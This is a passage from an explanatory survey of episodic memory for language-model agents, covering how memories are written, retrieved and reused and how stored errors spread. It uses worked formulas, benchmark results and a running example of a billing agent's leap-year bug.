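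Their system, Generative Semantic Workspaces, makes this inference when it stores the story. One component, the Operator, uses a language model to extract the people in each passage, their roles, current states and actions, and the time and place. For example, a man's role might be "suspect" and his state might change from "free" to "arrested". The Operator also records questions that later passages may answer, such as when the trial will be. A second component, the Reconciler, merges the new information with the existing record and assigns the same time and place to people who interact.

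On one version of EpBench, a test of memory for events in long narratives, the system scored 0.85 out of 1, ahead of other methods that use structured records. It also sent the model 51% fewer tokens per question than the alternative that sent the fewest. That figure doesn't include the computation needed to build the record, which requires the model to process every passage in advance. A wrong inference at this stage would also become part of the record. If the Reconciler wrongly placed Stewart at the museum, every later answer about where he was could repeat the mistake, unless the system also kept the original text.

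### A memory inside the model: Larimar

*Larimar* (Das, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) stores information in a fixed-size table of numbers, with 512 rows and 768 columns, that is part of the model. An encoder turns each piece of text into a list of 768 numbers. The system then calculates a weight for each row and changes the table so that the weighted sum of its rows is as close as possible to that list. When a question arrives, the system calculates weights for it in the same way and feeds the weighted sum of the rows to every layer of the language model as extra keys and values.

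Writing and forgetting use the same two equations:

C_new = C + α WᵀW

M_new = M + α C_new⁻¹ Wᵀ (Z − WM)

C records which parts of the table earlier entries used. The system sets α to 1 to write and to −1 to forget. Suppose the table holds a single number and every weight is 1. Writing 4 sets C to 1 and M to 4. Writing 6 then sets C to 2 and M to 4 + ½ × (6 − 4) = 5. The two entries share the same space, so the table now holds their average. Forgetting the 6 returns C to 1 and M to 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. In the full table, entries with different weights can stay more distinct, although they still share a fixed amount of space.

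Larimar stores new text in one step, without training on it, so it learns from a single exposure. However, its episodes are unordered sets of text samples, and the table has no separate field for a date or source. Das and colleagues tested it mainly on replacing facts, not on remembering events. With a small model, edits took 1.1 seconds, compared with 4.8 for ROME, a well-known knowledge-editing method. Larimar matched ROME when a question used the original wording, but scored 83.5% on paraphrases, compared with 96.4% for ROME. Larimar also has to be trained to use its table before it can store new text, which took 7.6 million examples.

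### When to write

Mem0 calls a language model after every exchange, including small talk that nobody will ask about. To make fewer calls, *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first saves each exchange as raw text with an embedding and calls a language model only when a topic recurs. With the settings for casual conversation, this happens when a new exchange has a similarity of at least 0.7 to five or more earlier ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model then puts these exchanges in chronological order and writes one or more summaries. It also checks the summaries against the original text and saves any important details they omitted as separate facts. If a later exchange closely matches an existing summary, the model merges it into that summary.

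Dai and colleagues counted the tokens that each method used on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini. Dividing the cost of building a memory by the tokens it saves on each question gives the number of questions needed to recover that cost:

| Method | Tokens to build, per conversation | Tokens per question | Questions to recover the cost, compared with reading everything | Compared with raw-history RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
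| Reading the whole conversation | 0 | 31,520 | – | – |
| Raw-history RAG | 0 | 6,280 | – | – |
| Mem0 | 1,520,800 | 2,110 | 52 | 365 |
| RecMem | 193,200 | 2,750 | 7 | 55 |

For a user who asks only a few questions about old conversations, Mem0's processing would use more tokens than it saves. These figures are for Mem0's older method, which makes a second model call. They count all tokens equally and don't account for differences in accuracy. RecMem answered 81% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for reading everything.

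RecMem depends heavily on the raw text it keeps. When Dai and colleagues removed that text, accuracy fell from 81% to 52%, because the system lost anything that had not recurred. Removing the summaries lowered accuracy by only about one point, although the model had already used them to decide which facts to save. Dai and colleagues call these summaries episodic memory, but a summary that combines six conversations no longer describes a particular event. The raw exchanges fit the term better because each one records a single occasion.

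Dai and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for recurrence also has a risk. If a user gives a safety instruction only once, RecMem will keep it as raw text and never summarise it or link it to related exchanges. It would store the billing agent's first leap-year crash the same way. When the refund code crashed, the agent could find that record only if a search of the raw text matched it.

A system could use surprise to decide what to store, which might help it keep rare events. Titans comes close to this, because unexpected input causes larger changes to its memory. EM-LLM uses surprise only to decide where to cut episodes, and stores everything that leaves the window. Surprising text isn't always important, however. A random serial number is hard to predict but may never matter again. An agent can learn that a repair worked from a developer's routine approval of the patch, even though the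 approval was easy to predict.

An agent can also choose when to write to memory, as in Nguyen and colleagues' ByteRover. Such an agent can use its understanding of the task to skip small talk and save the safety instruction. But it has to guess what will matter later, and an agent that considers the accounting tests a minor obstacle may save only the final patch.

For an agent that works on separate tasks, the end of a task is a natural time to write to memory. If the billing agent saved a summary after every step, its first entry would record the crash as fixed by moving the renewal to 1 March, and a later search could return that entry without the correction. At the end of the task, the agent knows which patch failed, which one passed and whether the developer accepted it. Some agents also write down a general lesson then. The software still needs to save the raw log during the task, because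 the agent never writes the final summary if the task crashes halfway.

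## Retrieving: how the right episode is found

The billing agent's record of last month's repair is useful only if a search finds it. The refund crash is a fairly easy case because both crash reports describe a date error involving leap years. A harder case would be an accountant's complaint that February's revenue report leaves out one customer's payment. The cause might be the same rule about renewals and the month of purchase, but the complaint doesn't mention leap years, renewals or a crash. Its embedding will probably be closer to those of other complaints about reports than to that of the repair record.

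### Searching by meaning and by keyword

Most memory software ranks entries by cosine similarity, which is the matching score of two embeddings after scaling both to the same length. A common alternative is BM25, which ranks entries by the words they share with the query. BM25 is good at finding a ticket number or an error code, but it fails when the useful entry uses different words from the query.

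*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared BM25 with cosine similarity on 1,540 questions about the LoCoMo conversations. Each search returned five entries. Averaged over three ways of storing the conversations, GPT-5-mini answered 57.1% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 73.4% with cosine similarity. A third method took the ten best entries from each search and had a language model choose five of them, which raised accuracy to 77.2%. This reranking step requires an extra model call for every question, and it can't recover an entry that both searches missed.

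Engineers often choose an embedding model by its score on MTEB, a set of tests that includes finding ordinary passages. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those scores predict how well a model finds memories, using 193 search tasks from 22 datasets that cover episodic, dialogue, semantic and procedural memory. Across the 30 embedding models tested, the correlation between overall LMEB scores and MTEB passage-search scores was only 0.27. For the episodic tasks, it was close to zero, at 0.06.

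This doesn't prove that episodes need a special kind of embedding. With only 30 models, the true episodic correlation could plausibly range from about −0.3 to 0.4, and the episodic tasks come from just two datasets. The semantic tasks, which involve finding sentences and paragraphs in papers, reports and books, resemble ordinary passage search, yet their correlation with MTEB was also low, at 0.19, so whatever weakens the correlation affects more than episodes. It is still worth testing an embedding model on the kind of memory it will search. Model size is a poor guide too, since one model with 435 million parameters had a higher overall score than another with 8 billion.

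Reranking helped much more than the choice of embedding model. A reranker can process the question and the entry together, whereas an entry's embedding exists before anyone asks a question. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 rerankers the same lists of up to 100 candidates. All 13 improved the overall score, and the best raised the episodic score from 61.8 to 79.4 out of 100.

### Adding recency and importance

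Similarity takes no account of when an event happened or how much it mattered. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, added both for a simulated town of 25 characters controlled by a language model. Each character has a list of dated observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". To decide what a character should do next, the software scores every observation:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

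Relevance is the observation's cosine similarity to the current situation. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the software saves the observation. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the observation. The software rescales all three numbers to run from 0 to 1 across all stored observations, and Park and colleagues set every weight α to 1.

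The effect of recency is easiest to see without importance and rescaling:

| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 240 | 0.995²⁴⁰ = 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Newer | 2 | 0.995² = 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.79 |

The combined score picks the newer entry, whereas similarity alone would pick the older one. This suits a simulated town, where Mei Lin's husband should remember that morning's talk with their son when she asks about the boy. The score would also favour the research group's current significance threshold over the old one.

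This scoring method works badly for the billing agent. After 30 days without being retrieved, last month's repair would have a recency of 0.03. Even with perfect relevance it would score 1.03, so only a much higher importance rating could put it above the newer entry in the table. The model would also have rated the repair's importance when it was made, before anyone knew that the same rule would cause trouble elsewhere. And because each retrieval resets an entry's recency, an entry retrieved once is more likely to be retrieved again, whether or not it helped.

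The rescaling also makes an entry's score depend on what else is in the store. If the store held only the two entries above, each would score 1 on one quality and 0 on the other, so they would tie. Despite these problems, *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the score.

### Following links from one memory to another

A search can also reach an episode through other memories. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) bases a search method on hippocampal indexing theory. Its example is a question about a Stanford professor who researches Alzheimer's disease. One passage might place a Professor Thomas at Stanford, and another might describe his work on Alzheimer's. Neither matches the whole question, and each competes with passages about thousands of other Stanford professors or Alzheimer's researchers.

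HippoRAG prepares for such questions by having a language model extract facts from every passage. It joins these facts into a graph, with names and concepts as nodes and relations as links. It also links names with very similar embeddings, in case they refer to the same thing. When a question arrives, the model picks out the key names, here "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's", and HippoRAG uses them as the partial cue for a form of pattern completion.

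It does this with personalised PageRank, an algorithm that ranks nodes by how often a random walker would visit them. At each step, HippoRAG's walker has a 50% chance of jumping back to one of the names in the question and a 50% chance of following a random link. Each node's score is therefore

score = 0.5 × restart share + 0.5 × Σ (neighbour's score / neighbour's number of links)

The restart share is ½ for each of the two names in the question and 0 for every other node. Suppose Stanford and Alzheimer's each link to Thomas and to one other person. Solving the equations gives Stanford and Alzheimer's ⅓ each, Thomas ⅙, and the other two people 1/12 each. Thomas scores twice as much as the other two people because the walker can reach him from both Stanford and Alzheimer's. The software then ranks each passage by the scores of the names in it. The full method also gives more weight to names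 that occur in few passages.

HippoRAG's top five results contained 89.1% of the needed passages on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining passages, compared with 68.2% for the best ordinary search. The gain was much smaller on a second set, 51.9% compared with 49.2%, and HippoRAG did slightly worse on a third. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute part of the large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA to its questions being built around named entities, which suit a graph of names.

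All three tests used document passages rather than a system's own experiences. *From RAG to Memory* (2025), which introduces HippoRAG 2, leaves episodic memory in long conversations to future work. For the billing agent, such a graph could lead from the February report to the renewal repair if both mentioned the same customer or accounting module. The path would not exist if the extraction step had left that name out.

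### Events that happened close together

Two memories can also be linked because the events happened around the same time. When people recall a list of words, one word tends to bring back those next to it, which psychologists call the contiguity effect. EM-LLM imitates this effect by retrieving neighbouring events.

The leading explanation for why recalling one word helps people recall nearby words is that they store each word together with a background of thoughts and associations that changes slowly. Recalling a word brings back its background, which resembles the background of nearby words and so acts as a cue for them. The simplest explanation is that people link each word to the next while the first is still in mind. But *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* describes experiments in which the effect remained even when people did a distracting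 task for sixteen seconds between words, long enough to clear the previous word from short-term memory.

Brain recordings fit this account. According to *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans*, Manning and colleagues found that recalling an item brought back activity associated with its neighbors in the list, and that the resemblance was weaker for items farther away. Time also seems to guide recall more strongly than place. In the experiments reported in *Time is of the essence*, people's recall generally followed the order in which they had seen items rather than where the items were, even in a task designed to encourage recall by location, though they could recall by location when told to.

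An agent often needs to know what happened just before or after a matching event. A search for a crash can miss a reviewer's objection to the resulting patch, because the two may share hardly any words.

### RippleMem: searching again from what was found

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RippleMem*, link memories both by meaning and by circumstances. A language model turns a conversation into short descriptions of events, each with its participants, place and time where these are known. The software links two events if their descriptions are similar enough, or if this score is at least 0.60:

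score = (0.5 × people + 0.2 × place + 0.3 × time) / total weight of the cues that both events have

"People" and "place" measure how much the two events' lists overlap. "Time" is 1 if the events overlap in time and otherwise e^(−gap / 7 days), so a one-week gap gives 0.37. If two events have the same participants, are a week apart and have no recorded place, they score (0.5 + 0.11) / 0.8 = 0.76, so the software links them.

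These weights suit conversations better than the billing agent's repairs. If the same agent and developer took part in every repair, any two repairs would score at least 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and all of them would qualify for a link. The software keeps at most six links of this kind per event, so that limit would rule out more links than the minimum score would.

When a question arrives, RippleMem searches by meaning, keyword and circumstances. A language model reads the results and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it chooses up to three of the retrieved events as starting points and describes the missing information. The software then looks within two links of those events for memories that match the description. For example, the first search for a question about a dinner might return the plan to meet a guest. The software could then follow links from that plan to the guest's food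 restriction and the type of restaurant, which came up in other conversations.

RippleMem answered 87.1% of the LoCoMo questions correctly. Without the second search, which follows links, accuracy fell to 83.1%. RF-Mem, which also expands its search from early results, reached 83.8% with the same stored events and the same number of results per question. The two systems differed only in how they retrieved, so this comparison is good evidence for RippleMem's search method.

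RippleMem's advantage nearly disappeared against MemPalace, an open-source program that retrieves whole sessions. MemPalace scored 86.7%, a difference of about seven questions out of 1,540. It gave the answering model far more text, 7,503 tokens per question compared with RippleMem's 1,472. But RippleMem also used an average of 2,881 tokens to decide whether and where to search again, so it reduced token use by less than those figures suggest.

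### Rebuilding the context around an event

Even with linked summaries, the model still works from fragments. *E-mem* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original text in overlapping segments and assigns each segment to a small language model, which the paper calls an assistant. A search selects segments by comparing the question with a summary of each segment, with embeddings of its full text, and with its keywords. Each selected assistant reads its whole segment and reports the relevant evidence with a date. A larger model combines the reports, using the dates to settle conflicts.

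For the billing agent, one assistant would read the log around the renewal crash and report that moving the date to 1 March had made two accounting tests fail. In the functional sense used here, the assistant is rereading a record, though Wang and colleagues describe this as re-experiencing the past.

With GPT-4o-mini as the larger model, E-mem scored 54.2 out of 100 on LoCoMo for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 44.7 for plain RAG. When Wang and colleagues removed the assistant models and gave the selected segments directly to GPT-4o-mini, the score fell to 38.3, below plain RAG. So restoring the surrounding text helped when separate models read each segment and passed on only what mattered, but not by itself. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one might handle the long text better.

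The reported token use is low, at 2,271 small-model tokens and 135 large-model tokens per question. However, the best segment length in the tests was about 8,000 tokens, so 2,271 tokens would not cover one segment. The small-model figure presumably leaves out text the assistants had already processed, which still takes computation and storage.

### Learning which memories help

All of these methods use a memory's content to estimate whether it will be useful. Software can also record whether the memory was useful in the past. *MemQ* (2026) describes a search that discards every memory below a similarity threshold. If none passes, the agent works without one. The search then ranks the remaining memories by a weighted sum of similarity and a Q-value, an estimate of how much retrieving that memory improves later results. The software updates the Q-values as the agent completes tasks.

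Suppose similarity and Q-value each have a weight of 0.5. A memory with similarity 0.8 and a Q-value of 0.2 scores 0.50, while one with similarity 0.7 and a Q-value of 0.9 scores 0.80. The second ranks higher because it has helped before. A new memory has no such history, so MemQ sometimes retrieves memories with low Q-values to check whether those estimates are too low.

Other systems learn the weights rather than a value for each memory. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) criticises the fixed weights in *Generative Agents* and instead searches for weights that improve later answers. The system uses the same weighted score to store, forget and retrieve memories. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to deciding what to keep, scoring each memory on eleven features, including whether the original task succeeded and how useful the memory has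 been since.

Learned usefulness works best when similar tasks recur often. The billing agent may need its leap-year repair only once every few years, which gives the software little to learn from. It is also hard to know whether a task would have succeeded without the memory.

### How retrieval fails, and how to tell from the logs

If the billing agent tries 1 March again, the search may have missed last month's repair, returned a misleading one, or returned the right one, which the model then didn't use. The patch is the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, a developer needs a log of the query, the entries returned, the text that reached the model, and the model's next action.

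| Failure | What the log contains | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the episode | The right entry is in the store but not in the results | Add the entry to the context and run the task again |
| The search returned a similar but wrong episode | A high-ranking entry from a different situation, followed by an action that copies it | Remove the entry and run the task again |
| The model ignored the right episode | The entry is in the context, but the action conflicts with it | State the relevant fact plainly and run the task again |

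A missed episode is the hardest retrieval error to notice, because the log of results doesn't show it. The developer has to search the store separately, for example by date or file name. If the entry isn't there, the mistake happened when the software wrote or deleted memories.

A retrieved entry can seem relevant but lack the detail needed to answer the question. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a system has stored that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Asked whether she would write from a coastal resort, the system retrieves an entry saying that she writes "only during certain visits to places". The entry is about the right person and habit but doesn't mention her hometown, so the model replies "maybe" instead of "no".

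*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) traces such errors by comparing a failed run with a run of the same task without memory and finding the first step where they differ. The comparison covered tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model attributed 52% of the failures to a memory entry the agent had followed. Some of these entries were wrong, while others were correct but belonged to a different situation.

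Researchers disagree about whether finding relevant entries or using them is the bigger problem. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, retrieval failures affected 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the method, while failures to use a relevant entry affected 4% to 8%. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that the most common failure was not using evidence that a search could reach.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Yuan and colleagues counted a retrieval failure whenever the results lacked enough information, even if the software had never stored the missing information. *MemTrace* counted evidence as reachable if a simple embedding search could find it, even though the failing system may not have shown it to the model.

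As search improves, failures to use the evidence also make up a larger share of errors. When Yuan and colleagues replaced BM25 with the combined search over raw conversations, retrieval failures fell from 35.3% to 11.4% of questions, while failures to use the evidence rose from 5.1% to 6.2%. Failures to use the evidence therefore went from about an eighth of all errors to a third. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found a similar shift in agents that had to fill in a tool's settings from memory, although missed evidence was still the largest category for the strongest systems.

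Even when the right entry reaches the model, an assistant may fail to understand it or fail to apply it, and *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests which of these happened. In its example, an assistant recommends a spring picnic in an open field to someone with a pollen allergy. The test first supplies the original conversation about the allergy. If the recommendation is still bad, the test replaces the conversation with a plain statement of the preference. An assistant that succeeds only with the plain statement failed to understand the conversation. One that still recommends the picnic failed to apply what it was told, and a better search won't fix that.

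## Acting on past episodes: gains and inherited errors

Once a search has put the right episode in the context window, the agent still has to decide how to use it. It might repeat what worked, avoid what failed, or follow a general rule drawn from several episodes. Any of these can help, but they can also lead the agent to repeat an old mistake in a new task.

### Estimating an action's value from similar moments

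Researchers gave game-playing networks an episodic memory years before they did so for language models. DeepMind's Atari networks needed more than 200 hours of play to match scores that people reached in two hours. A single lucky discovery was slow to affect their play, partly because their weights had to change slowly to avoid interference. In *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) added a memory that could change the agent's behaviour immediately.

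Their agent keeps a separate table for each action, such as jumping or waiting, with up to 500,000 entries in each. An entry's key is a list of numbers that a network computes from the screen. Its value estimates how many points the action leads to. The estimate adds up the points from the next 100 steps, counting later ones slightly less, and then adds the memory's own estimate of what follows. To judge an action, the agent finds the 50 nearest keys in that action's table and averages their values:

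estimated value = Σ (kᵢ × valueᵢ) / Σ kᵢ, where kᵢ = 1 / (squared distance to key i + 0.001)

Suppose the table for jumping has only three entries:

| Entry | Squared distance | k | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 10 | 5.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 4 | 1.1 |
| C | 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.3 |

The estimate for jumping is about 6.6. If the estimate for waiting is 5, the agent jumps. If the jump goes badly, the agent saves a new entry with a value of −8. When the same screen appears again, the distance to the new key is 0, so its k is 1,000 and the estimate for jumping falls to almost −8. The agent now waits because of a single bad experience.

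Pritzel and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, scoring each game so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. The memory sped up early learning. After 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, the median score was 55%, compared with 22% for the best method without an episodic memory. By 40 million frames, that other method had overtaken it, 89% to 83%.

An earlier design, *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), never lowered a stored value. In a game involving chance, one lucky result could therefore make the agent keep choosing a bad action. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) criticises both designs for generalising poorly and recommends combining such tables with an ordinary network.

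### Reusing trajectories, reflections and rules

A language model can read an episode, so a language agent does not have to reduce it to a number. The simplest method is to paste the trajectory of a similar past task into the context window as an example.

After a failed attempt, the agent in *Reflexion* (2023) writes a short account of what went wrong, and the software adds it to the context for the next attempt. This raised the success rate by 22 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. It also improved results by 20% on questions that require several documents and by up to 11% on programming problems. These agents could retry the same task, whereas the billing agent needs to use its memory of last month's repair to help with a different one.

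*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons from one task to another. Its agent practises on a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. A language model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns shared by successes on different tasks, and writes general rules from these comparisons. It can add, edit, upvote or downvote rules. A new rule starts with a count of two. Each edit or upvote adds one, each downvote subtracts one, and the software deletes the rule when its count reaches zero. For a new task, the agent receives the full list of rules and the most similar successful trajectories.

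Rules like these are abstractions, a term that also covers summaries and skills inferred from trajectories. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats abstraction as the most advanced stage of agent memory, after storing trajectories and correcting them. A rule takes up far less of the context window than the trajectories it came from and leaves out their dead ends. It may also apply to tasks that look different. Zhao and colleagues report that rules from one kind of task helped with another after a model adapted them using a few examples of the new kind.

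But the model has to decide which details to leave out. ExpeL's instructions tell it not to mention the attempts themselves, so that every rule will be generally applicable. From last month's repair, it might write "When a yearly date falls on 29 February, use 28 February instead." This rule omits the reason for choosing 28 February, which was the two failed accounting tests. If the company also offers free trials that must last at least a full year, 1 March would be the right date for those, but the agent couldn't tell that from the rule.

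### How closely agents follow what they retrieve

Stored mistakes matter more if agents copy what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this copying in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans the next three seconds of a car's path, and the third identifies attacks on a computer network. Each agent retrieves one to four past tasks and the outputs it gave, to use as examples.

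For every task, the researchers measured how similar the task was to the retrieved tasks and how similar the agent's output was to the retrieved output. For the hospital agent, they compared tasks by their embeddings and programs with a tool for detecting copied code. As the stores grew and the agents found closer matches, the agents' outputs also became more similar to the retrieved outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property.

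The evidence for copying is uneven. The researchers plotted running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, and two averages that both rise as a store fills can appear related even if the link on individual tasks is weak. The paper describes the driving agent's output similarity as a comparison between the planned path and the correct path, which, taken literally, measures accuracy instead of copying. The hospital agent's results are easier to interpret.

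In a separate experiment with the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues tested whether stored errors do harm. They kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the examples had been lowering its success rate. When the agent stored every result, the gap between using its own paths and using the correct ones grew over time, because flawed paths led it to produce more flawed paths, which it also stored. The researchers call this error propagation.

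They then compared four policies for adding records. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed successfully:

| Records in the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All new results | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| New results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| New results that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

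Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, clearly so for two of the three agents. Checking results against the correct answer worked best for all three, and the hospital agent's store was less than half the size of one that kept everything. Xiong and colleagues call this strict policy human evaluation, but they simulated the human with an answer key, which a deployed agent would not have. For the billing agent, automated tests and the developer's review are a partial substitute.

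Deleting records also helped when the agent's results were judged reliably. One policy removed any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. When results were judged against the answer key, the policy raised the hospital agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Some of the deleted records had looked as relevant as the others, but the agent's outputs resembled them much less, so they were poor examples to follow.

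A simpler policy deleted records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. For the hospital agent, this reduced the store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. Using both policies left 248 records and gave a score of 42.9%. The paper's formula for combining them deletes a record only if it fails both tests, but that would not leave fewer records than either policy alone, so the software presumably deleted records that failed either test.

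### How a deleted rule can come back

An error in a trajectory spreads when an agent retrieves the trajectory and copies it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a less direct way that errors in abstractions spread, which they call error reproduction.

Suppose the billing agent has saved its rule about 28 February and applies it to the free trials. Some trials now end a day early, but no test checks their length, so the repair passes. A developer later sees that the rule is too broad and deletes it. The store still contains the trial repair's trajectory, marked as a success. The next time the software looks for patterns in recent successes, it finds two repairs that used 28 February and writes the same rule again.

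To break this cycle, the developer would also have to find and correct every trajectory that the rule had influenced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou instead propose Anti-Persistence, a design that stores trajectories and their outcomes but no abstractions. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar trajectories and either reads them as they are, extracts useful patterns of action from the successes, turns the successes into a plan, or turns the failures into a list of mistakes to avoid. After the task, the software discards any advice the agent wrote and saves only the new trajectory and its outcome.

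The software chooses among the four options by looking up as many as ten similar past attempts and scoring each option:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of past attempts the agent looked up, and n is the number that used this option. The average reward gives more weight to attempts that are recent or very similar, and the reward is slightly lower when writing advice took an extra model call. For example, if two of ten attempts used the list of mistakes, with an average reward of 0.65, that option scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. An option used in four of the ten, with an average reward of 0.10, scores 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48. The second term raises the scores of rarely used options, so the agent is more likely to try them.

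Anti-Persistence does not completely prevent an agent from repeating errors. Bad advice can still shape a trajectory, and the agent may later draw the same bad advice from it. But the store holds no faulty rule for the agent to retrieve directly, and the agent works out its advice again for each new task.

### Results for and against discarding abstractions

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested the design with three language models on ALFWorld, on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and on ScienceWorld (school science experiments in text). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and measured its success on new tasks, averaging over three runs:

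| Model and tasks | No memory | Reflexion | Trajectories | Abstractions | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
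| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 33.9% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 44.5% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine rows. With Gemma, Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld, and keeping both trajectories and abstractions did better on ScienceWorld. Averaged over all nine rows, Anti-Persistence scored 59.9%, trajectories alone 53.5%, abstractions alone 49.0%, and trajectories with abstractions 49.3%. Adding abstractions to trajectories lowered the score in seven rows.

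These averages do not isolate the effect of discarding advice, because Anti-Persistence also selects how to use its trajectories. A more direct test compared it with a version that saved its advice for later tasks, which lowered success in all four settings. With Llama on ALFWorld, the success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the rate with no memory. With Qwen, it fell by 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

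The evidence that errors carry over into later abstractions is weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged an abstraction as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. Abstractions derived from trajectories that had used a flagged one were usually more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points. But an abstraction might be flagged because the agent retrieved it mainly for hard tasks, and the abstractions derived from those trajectories could come from the same hard tasks. The researchers accept that their analysis cannot show that one error caused another.

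Another of their experiments suggests that a false rule may do less damage than expected. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule, for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. Qwen succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones, which is about one task fewer than without skills. Incorrect rules may do more harm when an agent keeps acting on them for many rounds, but this experiment did not test that.

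Some of Llama's low scores may also have come from stopping early, which a long or confusing context could cause without any faulty rule. With both kinds of memory on ScienceWorld, it averaged only 1.15 model calls per task, so it seems to have stopped almost immediately on most of them.

The size of Anti-Persistence's advantage also depends on its settings. One setting controls how quickly old results lose weight when the software chooses among the four options. Changing it from 0.998 to 0.990 lowered Qwen's ALFWorld score from 96.0% to 87.3%, not far above the 84.4% for plain trajectories. The default value gave the best result in every such test. If the researchers chose the defaults by testing them on these same tasks, the main comparison would favour their method. Anti-Persistence also uses only slightly fewer model calls, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for plain trajectories.

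### Forgetting under a fixed budget

A system that saves a trajectory from every task may eventually have to delete some. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares ways to choose which to delete, using a GPT-5-mini agent that can keep 50 records.

On ordinary ALFWorld tasks, the agent did much better with any of the memory stores than without one, but the differences between the stores were too small to rank them. Over two runs of 100 tasks, it completed an average of 86 without memory, 97.5 with an unlimited store, and 96 when it always deleted its oldest record. Scoring records on features such as success, age and redundancy gave 96 or 97.5, depending on the weights the researcher chose. In one of the runs, deleting records at random did as well as one of the scoring methods.

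The study then added three fake failures after every real record, each copying that record's task description. The share of retrieved records that were relevant fell from 20.2% to 12.4% with the unlimited store, and from 15.8% to 3.8% when the agent deleted its oldest records. With the better scoring method, the share stayed almost the same, at 16.6%. The copied descriptions matched new tasks closely, so a similarity search could not filter out the fake records.

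Even so, the agent that deleted its oldest records completed 94 of 100 tasks, compared with 97 for the better scoring method and 88 without memory. This seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that storing failures made agents worse than storing nothing new, possibly because these records stated whether the attempt had failed, so the agent could treat a failure as a warning, whereas Xiong and colleagues' agents received past outputs as examples to follow. GPT-5-mini is also stronger than GPT-4o-mini and may be better at ignoring bad examples. Most conditions had only one run, and the fake records were easy to recognise by the features the scoring method used.

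Deleting rarely retrieved records would be risky for the billing agent, because its leap-year repair is one of them. A deletion policy could protect such records if it also depended on how unusual they are, which the redundancy score partly measures.
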